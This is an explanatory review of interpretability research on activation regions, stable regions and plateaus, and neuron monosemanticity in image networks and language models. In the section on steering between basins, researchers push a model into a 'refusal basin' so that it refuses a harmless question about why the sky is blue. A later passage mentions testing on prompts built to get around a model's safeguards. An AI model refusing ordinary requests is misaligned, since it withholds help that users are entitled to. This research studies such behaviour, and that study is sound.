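The paper first proves that, for almost every input and every setting of the weights, a small enough change to the weights leaves the input's activation pattern the same. No pre-activation is exactly zero for such an input, so each can change slightly without changing sign. The proof does not show that patterns settle during training, because a training step may be large enough to change a sign.

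To test that, Pérez-Corral and colleagues chose a fixed set of validation images or texts for each network. After every training step, they recorded the share of neurons whose state had changed for these inputs and the average change in the weights. They rescaled both curves to a common range and compared their average heights. A lower average means more of the change happened in a short period, usually near the start.

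The activation patterns had the lower average in 17 of 18 combinations of network and dataset. The ratio was 12 for the language model GPT-2 and 11 for an image transformer, but only 1.12 for a ResNet34 on CIFAR-100. The exception was a small fully connected network on MNIST, with a ratio of 0.71. Because each curve has its own scale, a ratio of 12 does not mean that the patterns settled twelve times sooner. For transformers, the patterns cover only the ReLU layers, not attention.

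The measurements do not use class labels, so they do not rule out that images of the same class settle into very different activation patterns while images of different classes settle into similar ones. If the patterns settle early in training, later training would change the affine maps more than the grouping of the data. That would make a finished network's regions easier to study, but it would not make the groups meaningful.

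Early settling is compatible with the late migration in Humayun and colleagues' networks, partly because the networks trained for different lengths of time. The MNIST network in the 2026 experiments stopped after 15 passes through its data, whereas the second fall in Humayun and colleagues' MNIST network began after about 2,000. Also, a data point's pattern changes only when a border crosses that point, so once a border has left the neighbourhood of the images, it can travel a long way through the empty space between classes without changing any image's pattern.

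## Moving activations across borders

To measure how much a network's output changes when an activation crosses borders, researchers alter the activations in one layer and run the remaining layers on the new values. Border counts show only where the borders lie. Black and colleagues altered activations this way to test their third prediction, that a classifier's top class tends to change where a scaled activation vector crosses a dense band of borders.

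### Scaling an activation vector

They recorded an image's activations in inception3a, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1, and multiplied them all by the same factor, which they varied. For each factor, they measured the class scores and the density of borders around the scaled activations.

Border density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin in every direction Black and colleagues examined, as if a shell of borders surrounded the origin. As the vector grew longer, it crossed fewer borders, but the top class still changed many times. They had expected dense borders at those changes. They concluded that borders seem to mark only the "inner bound" of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

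The geometry of a ray explains why this can happen. Scaling an activation vector v by a factor t moves it along a ray from the origin. A neuron in the next layer with weights w and bias b has the pre-activation t(w·v) + b, which is zero only at t = −b/(w·v). For example, if w·v = 2 and b = −1, the neuron switches on at t = 0.5. If a neuron's bias is small compared with its response to v, any switch happens close to the origin. Neurons in later layers can switch several times, but there are finitely many regions and each is convex, so a ray passes through any region at most once and eventually enters one that it never leaves.

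Inside that last region, every class score is an affine function of t. Suppose the score for "cougar" is 2t + 10 and the score for "cheetah" is 3t + 1. The top class changes at t = 9, although the vector crosses no border there. The class can therefore change at large scales even if borders are sparse.

Black and colleagues also scaled vectors of Gaussian noise and found the same peak, but an untrained network had no peak. Training therefore seems to create the shell. The shell surrounds meaningless vectors as well as those from real images, so it can't mark the limits of any particular feature. Black and colleagues suspect it arises because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained network has just as many dimensions.

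Biases may matter more. Untrained networks often start with biases at or near zero, and without biases, scaling an activation cannot switch any neuron on or off. This would explain both the missing peak and why the untrained network's top class never changed with scale. The comparison would then show only that training adds biases.

### Moving from one image to another

Besides scaling activation vectors, Black and colleagues changed their direction while keeping their length fixed, gradually turning the vector for one image towards the vector for another. This method, spherical interpolation, keeps the path away from the shell, whereas a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 would pass within 0.71 of the origin. They estimated the border density at each position along the path from 150 random points nearby.

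One such path in inception3a passed through several other classes before reaching its target. Polytope boundaries were densest in the middle of the path, where the class changed most often. This fits the claim that polytope boundaries follow semantic ones, but Black and colleagues describe the trend as "relatively weak".

They then averaged 200 interpolations for each of several layers. In early layers, border density rose about halfway along the path, which they attribute to the path leaving the area that typical activations occupy. That explanation doesn't involve classes. In later layers, the density fell and the curve flattened, which they take as a sign that the regions there are more monosemantic. But if borders gather between classes, the later layers should have the clearest peak in the middle, because they separate the classes best. The averages agree with the earlier finding that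 borders are slightly denser between images of different classes, but they don't show a distinct band of borders where one class ends.

### Normalisation in transformers

Scaling matters less in transformers, the type of network used for language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In GPT-2, each layer first normalises its input with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. So the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

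A commenter on the online version of the polytope paper argued that rescaling activations should favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Rescaling a vector preserves its direction but might push it into a different region, which could lose a feature represented by the original region. The scaling factor also depends on every feature present, so it would be hard for the network to control.

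Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable, but pointed out that when all borders pass through the origin, "polytopes will essentially be directions". Each region then contains activation vectors of any length within a range of directions. Sharkey said the team had not thought much about normalisation, and wanted to know whether its effect was strong enough for researchers to ignore regions.

The commenter's point holds for a single MLP layer. The layer receives the same input from (1, 2, 3) as from (2, 4, 6), so the vector's length doesn't affect the layer's activation pattern. Borders still separate some directions from others, so adding a second feature can change the vector's direction enough to move it across a border.

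This point doesn't hold across several layers, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Let x be the stream and f the layer's output. Doubling x leaves f the same, so the new stream is 2x + f, which generally has a different direction from x + f. The next layer may therefore produce a different pattern.

*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can also remove every LayerNorm from all GPT-2 models with little loss of performance. For GPT-2 XL, the prediction error (cross-entropy) rose by only 0.03. But these models were first trained with LayerNorm, so its influence on what they learned may remain.

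### Stable regions in language models

Language models respond to altered activations in steps, but the steps are much larger than single ReLU regions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identified "stable regions" in which small changes to the activations barely affect the output. At the boundary of such a region, a small change can alter the output a great deal.

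They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, which gave two vectors, A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced A with the blend A + α(B − A), using 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. If F(X) is the final layer's vector when X takes the place of A, the change in output is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Dividing by d(1) gives a relative distance that starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the remaining layers acted as a single affine map, the relative distance would equal α and its graph would be a straight line. A stable region appears on the graph as a flat stretch, and its boundary appears as a jump.

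The first tests used six pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, with the prompts in each pair differing only in the last word. In one dissimilar pair, "The house at the end of the street was" continued with either "very" or "in", and the model's top predictions for the next word were "quiet" and "a" respectively. In one similar pair, a cloud of either "mist" or "dust" rose from a book. For the dissimilar pairs, d(α) had two flat stretches with a sharp jump between them, while for the similar pairs it was nearly a straight line. The gap between the scores of the two predicted words changed much as d(α) did for the dissimilar pairs, so the jump reflected a change in the model's prediction.

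Janiak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that similar prompts share a stable region and dissimilar prompts do not. However, their standard of similarity is uneven, since they count "her" and "him" at the end of a sentence about a phone call as dissimilar, but "pages of" and "pages in" as similar. A straight line is also ambiguous, because untrained models produce nearly straight lines and have no stable regions. Dividing by d(1) hides the size of the total change.

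A larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, with Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, though the steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Either the number of stable regions grew or their boundaries became sharper. On maps of two-dimensional slices of OLMo-7B's activation space, smooth gradients turned into distinct patches during training, and a few patches seemed to split.

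In these unrelated pairs only the last token's vector changes, so at α = 1 the model combines the first passage's earlier words with the second passage's last token. This may partly explain why pairs with nearly straight curves (a maximum slope below 1.2) consistently ended in the same token, even when the passages had nothing else in common. For instance, one passage ended "And when the" and another "how much I am in the". After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still reflects mainly the token itself, so the stable regions in this test may separate tokens more than meanings.

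Pairs with very steep curves (a maximum slope above 10) ended in different tokens, but most random pairs do too. When Janiak and colleagues altered the activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not. In the larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar prompts were harder to tell apart. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, stable regions may divide more finely as models improve.

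### One jump and thousands of borders

Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B by counting how many gates changed sign. A gate is a neuron whose value controls how much of another signal passes through. A change in its sign corresponds roughly to crossing a ReLU border, although the border is blurred because Qwen2's gates use a smooth function. Hundreds or thousands of gates typically changed sign between the two ends of a path, but the output usually jumped only once.

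The count covers only net changes in the last layer's 4,864 gates, so Janiak and colleagues call it a weak lower bound on the number of borders crossed. They also call their evidence about size indirect, because they measured neither the size nor the number of stable regions.

Even so, the comparison suggests that sharp changes in output happen at a much coarser scale than single borders. This is unsurprising, since the output is continuous at every border and only its slope changes. The comparison doesn't show where on the path the gates switch. If they switch evenly along it, the borders would be little help in locating the jump. If they switch mostly at the jump, the edge of a stable region would be a dense band of borders.

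A small ReLU network shows how such a band can form. Let each of ten layers apply the function

g(x) = ReLU(1.5x − 0.25) − ReLU(1.5x − 1.25)

to a number between 0 and 1. This function is 0 up to x = 1/6, rises with a slope of 1.5, and is 1 from x = 5/6 onwards. One layer has only a mild effect. Ten layers together have a slope of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, in the middle, so the output is 0 for inputs up to 0.491 and 1 for inputs from 0.509.

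The network has 20 borders and 21 regions. The ten regions on the left all give 0, the ten on the right all give 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 entirely within the region between them. Each stable region thus contains ten ReLU regions, and 18 of the 20 borders have the same constant output on both sides. Even so, the band of borders marks the change well. Fourteen of the 20 lie between 0.4 and 0.6, because each layer's borders are 1.5 times closer to the middle than those of the layer before.

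Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found a similar build-up in GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between prompts that differed only in the last token and recorded the effect in every later layer. Each layer flattened the stable stretches, or plateaus, and sharpened the jump between them. Fixing the outputs of the attention blocks at their average over the whole path made little difference, but doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus therefore depend on the MLP blocks, which contain the on/off neurons. They were almost the same in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

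They also measured the border density of each MLP layer at every step along the path. The density rose by a "medium-sized" amount at the jump. This rise was fairly consistent across layers and absent for a pair of prompts without plateaus.

This is the most direct evidence that borders gather where a language model's output changes, but the curves come from example prompts, and Shinkle and Heimersheim don't report an average over many pairs. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so the borders they counted are blurred. Shorter residual stream vectors near the jump could also explain the higher density of borders there. A step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one, so if they measured the steps before normalisation, this alone would raise the density. They suggest repeating the count in the OPT models, which use ReLU.

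### Plateaus around real activations

Interpolation only explores the space between two real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had earlier turned activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions. The model's predictions stayed on a plateau, barely changing until the angle reached about 40 degrees. There was no plateau when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation. In this respect, plateaus are better evidence of learned structure than the shell of borders in InceptionV1, which also surrounded noise.

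The experiment came from a theory that interference from superposition could build up from layer to layer, so the model needs some way to remove small errors. Such error correction would produce a plateau. But a commenter pointed out that a model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions would give the same results without superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel also acknowledge that GPT-2 might simply behave strangely on unusual inputs.

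Their second result has held up less well. Turning an activation towards another real activation seemed to affect the output more than turning it in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline, and an edit to the original report says that the choice of baseline may explain much of the difference.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder. These resembled real activations but did not have similar plateaus around them. A list of feature directions therefore leaves out some property of real activations that affects the later layers.

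### Feature directions at the edge of a plateau

The shape of a plateau can show whether its edge is related to features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far they had to rotate an activation before the output changed by a set amount. They tested single directions and mixtures of two. Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions, which are average differences in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

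After rescaling so that each single direction reaches the edge at a distance of 1, they fitted the edge with the curve xᵖ + yᵖ = 1. If p = 2, the curve is part of a circle, and mixtures reach the edge at the same distance as single directions. If p is larger, the curve bulges outwards and a mixture has to go further. For directions representing wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40, so an even mixture has to go about 6% further (2^(1/2 − 1/2.4) ≈ 1.06). As p grows without limit, the curve approaches a square, which is what separate thresholds for the two features would produce.

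| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Chosen for a large effect on later layers (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive result also held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The plateaus in Gemma-2-9B suggest that Gemma may be less of an exception than the 2024 results indicated.

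These results are consistent with feature directions helping to determine where a stable region ends, so explanations based on regions and on directions could both be right. But a 6% difference is far below the 41% that separate thresholds would give. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their candidate directions match the model's features only roughly, which would bring p closer to 2. They also note that plateaus might come from general robustness rather than error correction. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

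### Steering from one basin to another

If stable regions carry meaning, moving an activation into a particular region should have a predictable effect. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* by moving activations around circles centred on the origin and measuring how fast the output of a block of layers changed. A basin is a stretch where the output changes slowly, and a barrier is a stretch of fast change between two basins.

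Two activations from real text usually had a barrier between them, while artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared a basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles fell into separate basins, one for each language, and the English basin was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues chose the plane for these maps using the average differences between the languages, so the separation is unsurprising. The barriers between the basins are more informative, because this choice of plane does not guarantee barriers.

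They then used the basins to steer the model from English to Chinese. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, usually at the same strength for every token. They chose a strength for each token that placed its activation at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On English web text, the model's next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The share of tokens that were clearly not Chinese fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. The improvement is small but statistically significant, and it shows that a basin's position helps predict what the model will do.

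In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant responses lay in different basins. Moving only the first token of a response into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

Languages and refusals are broad distinctions, and it is unclear whether narrower concepts have basins too. Finlayson and colleagues also defined basins by how fast the output changes and did not count borders. Their results support the view that parts of activation space have meanings, but don't show that those parts are groups of ReLU regions.

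### Regions fitted to the data

Regions can also come from the activations alone, without reference to what later layers do with them. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a collection of up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions along which its members mainly vary. An activation is then approximately

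x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of its cloud, the columns of W are the ten directions, and z gives the position along them. This resembles the local feature directions that Black and colleagues proposed.

Some clouds were broad, such as a film cloud whose directions separated genres, and others were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Gemma's clouds tended to be narrow and Llama's broad, and using more clouds made them narrower. Broader concepts, such as emotions, spanned several neighbouring clouds.

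Shafran and colleagues also tested the clouds by moving activations part of the way towards a cloud's centre. In most settings, this steered the model's text towards the intended concept better than sparse autoencoder features did. Location in activation space can therefore be useful for identifying and controlling meaning. However, the method doesn't use activation patterns, so a single cloud may contain many ReLU regions, and its edge may cut through others.

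## Whether a single neuron's threshold marks a difference in meaning

Each border between regions lies on the zero line of one neuron, so evidence about what neurons mean also bears on what borders mean. A border separates two meanings only if its neuron responds to one kind of thing and the zero line lies where that kind of thing starts or stops. A neuron can respond to only one kind of thing and still have its zero line somewhere else.

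Three publications from late 2026 argue that most neurons in current language models have one meaning, or close to it. The neurons they describe differ from the ReLU neurons that Black and colleagues had in mind.

### Gated neurons

Many open language models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, use a gated neuron called SwiGLU, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes. A ReLU neuron has one pre-activation, while a SwiGLU neuron has two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

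Swish(g) · z

where g = w_gate·x, z = w_in·x and Swish(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). The neuron multiplies this activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream.

The first factor, Swish(g), acts as a gate. It is close to g when g is large and positive, so the gate is open, and close to 0 when g is very negative, so the gate is closed. The second factor, z, can have either sign, so the neuron can add or subtract its output vector when the gate is open. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles.

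The gate doesn't close completely. Swish falls slightly below zero for negative g, reaching about −0.28 near g = −1.28, so there are four combinations of signs:

| g | z | Swish(g) | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | adds the output vector strongly |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts it strongly |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 | subtracts it weakly |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 | adds it weakly |

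Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate opens when the next word should be a verb, and whose z and output vector both represent the word "review". If the residual stream already represents "review", the neuron strengthens it when the gate is open and weakens it when the gate is slightly below zero. Crossing g = 0 therefore reverses what the neuron does, but its effect is tiny near that point.

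A SwiGLU neuron's activation is zero on two surfaces, g = 0 and z = 0. The gradient changes smoothly across both, whereas it changes abruptly at a ReLU border. At g = 0, the gradient approaches ½z·w_gate from both sides, because Swish has a slope of ½ there and no corner. Crossing z = 0 switches the neuron from one pole to the other.

Even with a sharp gate, a gated network would not have the affine regions of a ReLU network. ReGLU uses ReLU as the gate, so its activation has a corner at g = 0. But where g > 0, the activation is g·z, a product of two linear functions. If g = x and z = y, raising x by 1 adds 2 to the activation when y is 2 and 10 when y is 10, so no single affine map covers the region. Findings about gated neurons therefore apply to ReLU boundaries only by analogy, with the sign of the gate treated as the on/off state.

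### The case that neurons have one meaning

Black and colleagues turned to regions partly because neurons in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the evidence.

InceptionV1's last layer originally seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow" and to weak tools that made those layers look worse. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

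The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Nick Cammarata's essay, describes a new interpretation in which the neuron's positive pole responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and jets of flame, and its negative pole responds to round shapes such as balls and wheels. Fur and whiskers appeared in the images that earlier researchers generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs.

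If this reading is right, the neuron's border has a meaning but doesn't match the classes, since cats and cars lie on the same side of it. Whether "V shape" is a single meaning depends on how one counts concepts.

Cammarata also tested for superposition by shrinking one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. According to 高, the ten neurons stayed interpretable and covered broader categories. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. If the network had packed unrelated features together, the neurons would have been incoherent. The test is weaker than it looks, though, because Elhage and colleagues predict superposition for rare features, and nearly every photograph contains curves.

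Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of the poles have one main function, though many of these also have minor, related uses. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

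Other researchers still hold the older view. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe each neuron as contributing to several features in a context-dependent way, but they state this as background and do not test it. A small exploratory study, *Do we need sparsity afterall*, found that most MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B were polysemantic and active on much of the text.

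Cammarata's account removes one reason for preferring regions to neurons and raises doubts about how far results from InceptionV1 apply to better-designed networks. But it doesn't solve the scaling problem, since lengthening a vector can still change its effect even when its direction stays the same. If most neurons do have one meaning, a single neuron's boundary becomes more interesting because it would belong to a nameable concept, and it would matter where in the neuron's activation range that concept begins.

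### Strong and weak activations

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the weaker activations contribute in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in one layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

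They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If a neuron is positive on more than 3% of tokens and negative on more than 3%, zero lies between those two percentiles, where the neuron has little influence.

Strong activations were also easier to describe. AI agents described each neuron, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing a neuron, but this figure covers only the high-activation range. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

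Large gate values also seem to matter in much smaller models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the gate's response to large positive values made predictions worse in trained SwiGLU models with 9 million and 30 million parameters. But models trained from the start with a gate that fades at large values did about as well as ordinary ones, with a difference of around 0.1%. SwiGLU models thus learn to rely on large gate values, though other designs can do without them.

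In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a single neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector.

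One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes the word by subtracting its output vector. The neuron has one meaning if we define meaning by its output, but at least two if we define it by the texts that activate it.

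In the rank-one formula for crossing a ReLU border, u vᵀ, v describes what the neuron responds to and u describes what it changes. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure concerns the output side, u. The border's position depends on the input side, so a neuron whose output has one meaning may still have a border that does not separate anything recognisable.

### Why zero is usually a poor place to look

None of these studies measured what happens to meaning when a neuron crosses zero. But an activation has to pass through its weakest values to cross zero, so if weak activations matter little, it is reasonable to infer that a zero crossing is usually a poor marker of a change in meaning, even for a monosemantic neuron.

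Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose its activation is 8 on text about the *Titanic*, 2 on text about other voyages, and between −0.1 and 0.1 on unrelated text. Going from another voyage to the *Titanic* changes the activation by 6 without crossing zero. That is thirty times the change from −0.1 to 0.1, which does cross zero. The most natural boundary for the concept is somewhere between 2 and 8.

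This reasoning assumes that many inputs fall close to zero. If a neuron is always far below or far above zero, the threshold cleanly separates the two groups of inputs. Keup and Helias looked for this kind of gap in their poker networks.

The thresholds of some language model neurons may mark a difference in meaning. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the OPT models, recording only whether each neuron was on or off. In the early layers, many neurons turned on for particular tokens or short sequences of tokens, so the on/off state alone was informative. But in some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never turned on across a large and varied collection of text, so their thresholds did not separate any of the inputs in it.

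A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B is a clearer exception, because its weak activations are the meaningful ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, sorted its activations by the signs of g and z. Its output vector closely matches the word "again". They found:

- With both values positive, or with only z positive, there was no obvious pattern.
- With g positive and z negative, which accounted for 67.7% of activations, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".
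- With both values negative, which accounted for 17.3%, the strongest activations often came where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, for instance after "once".

When z is negative, crossing g = 0 therefore switches this neuron from one recognisable use to another. The gate factor in the "again" cases is at most 0.28 in size, so a ranking by strength could easily miss them. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron as an example and do not estimate how common such cases are.

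### Many weak crossings at once

Even if one weak crossing has almost no effect, thousands of them together might have a large one, depending on how their output vectors line up. Suppose 320 neurons have activations of size 1, the other 3,776 have activations of size 0.05, and all output vectors have length 1. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the strong activations add up to a vector of length √320, or about 17.9, and the weak ones to a vector of length 0.05 × √3,776, or about 3.1. If all the weak contributions point the same way instead, their total length is 0.05 × 3,776, or about 189, which is about ten times the strong total.

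The experiment by Tigges and colleagues tests this directly by removing all the weak activations together. The loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that their effects mostly do not add up on ordinary text. That rise is still noticeable. For a model with a loss of 2, it would be an increase of 0.058, which would raise perplexity, a common measure of prediction error, by about 6%.

The experiment also only sets each weak activation to zero, whereas reversing its sign would change it by twice as much. Thousands of real crossings could therefore have a larger joint effect than removing the weak activations.

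Average loss may also hide damage. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that destroying 95% of the circuits in a large model such as GPT-4 might not change its output much, because the remaining 5% could handle many of the most common predictions. The removed circuits might still be essential for rarer tasks. If so, a small rise in the loss shows that weak activations seldom matter for predicting common text, but not that they lack meaning.

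testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related objection. The results depend on the texts that Tigges and colleagues used, and interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly. The post suggests repeating the tests on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A crossing that hardly matters on ordinary text might matter on these.

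An earlier attempt to make neurons easier to interpret used SoLU, an activation function that strengthens a layer's largest activations relative to its small ones. The share of MLP neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60% with SoLU, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*. But SoLU may also have hidden other features and made them harder to interpret. A layer whose strong activations are easy to describe could likewise carry further information in its weak ones.

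Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This supports the idea that neurons act together, but it doesn't show that their activations were weak.

Far more gates changed sign in Qwen2-0.5B than there were jumps in the output, so most single crossings could not have marked a jump. The border density measure can still be informative, because a dense band of crossings can coincide with a large change in the strong activations.

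### How the numbers change with model size

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, late November 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP in each layer, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

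In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
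| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the fixed percentage. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount, which makes the test stricter.

This result does not undermine the weak-activation inference for single borders, since even the smallest Gemma model could lose the weakest 62% of its activations on each token. But the figures imply that the number of removable neurons also rises, from about 23,000 to about a million per token in Gemma 3, so there are far more weak crossings that could have a combined effect. If a token depends on 286,000 strong activations, a clear label for each neuron would still not give a short account of what the model is doing.

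Far fewer neurons can account for a narrow behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons almost fully controlled whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. They set the other neurons to their average activations instead of zero, which preserves any constant contribution from the weak ones. They also measured only the choice between two verb forms, whereas the loss covers the whole prediction.

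The 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it controls which tokens reach them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when K-means grouped the tokens instead. The study does not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. A planned follow-up study will use labelling to test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which counting active neurons cannot confirm or refute.

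Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, found a similar pattern among neurons that respond alike in independently trained models. Larger models had more of these neurons, and each responded more selectively, but they made up a smaller share of the total. The remaining neurons showed no such trend towards a single concept. A larger model may therefore contain more thresholds that correspond to a clear concept, but the number that do not may grow even faster.

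## What it would mean for a region to have one meaning

The experiments so far assessed meaning by class labels, the network's predictions, descriptions people wrote after looking at examples, and changes in the output. These standards rest on three accounts of what gives a region its meaning: the inputs that fall in it, the affine map the network applies there, and what later layers do with the result.

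### Inputs, maps and effects

The most common approach is to describe what the inputs in a region share. This fails for regions that contain no data, and there are many of them. MNIST contains 70,000 images, but Humayun and colleagues found 123,156 regions in one window of an MNIST network. At least 53,156 of those regions contain no MNIST image, so this approach gives them no meaning. The network still has an affine map for each of them and will apply it to any new image that falls there.

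A region with a single input has the opposite problem, because too many descriptions fit. If the input is a photo of a white dog on grass, the region could mean "dog", "white animal", "lawn" or just "this photo".

The affine map exists whether or not a region has any inputs. But two regions can have the same map and contain quite different things. Consider a network with one positive input x and the output

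ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2)

When x is below 1, only the first neuron is on and the output is x. When x is above 2, all four neurons are on and their terms again add up to x. If cats give values of x below 1 and trucks give values above 2, the network applies the same map to both, although their activation patterns differ in three of the four neurons. The map describes what the network does to an input, and a network can pass an input on unchanged whatever the input means.

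Comparing maps by the Frobenius norm, as Black and colleagues suggest, makes such matches more common, because the norm applies only to the matrices, not the added vectors. The maps x and x + 100 would count as identical. Black and colleagues reduce the problem by also requiring the regions in a group to be near one another.

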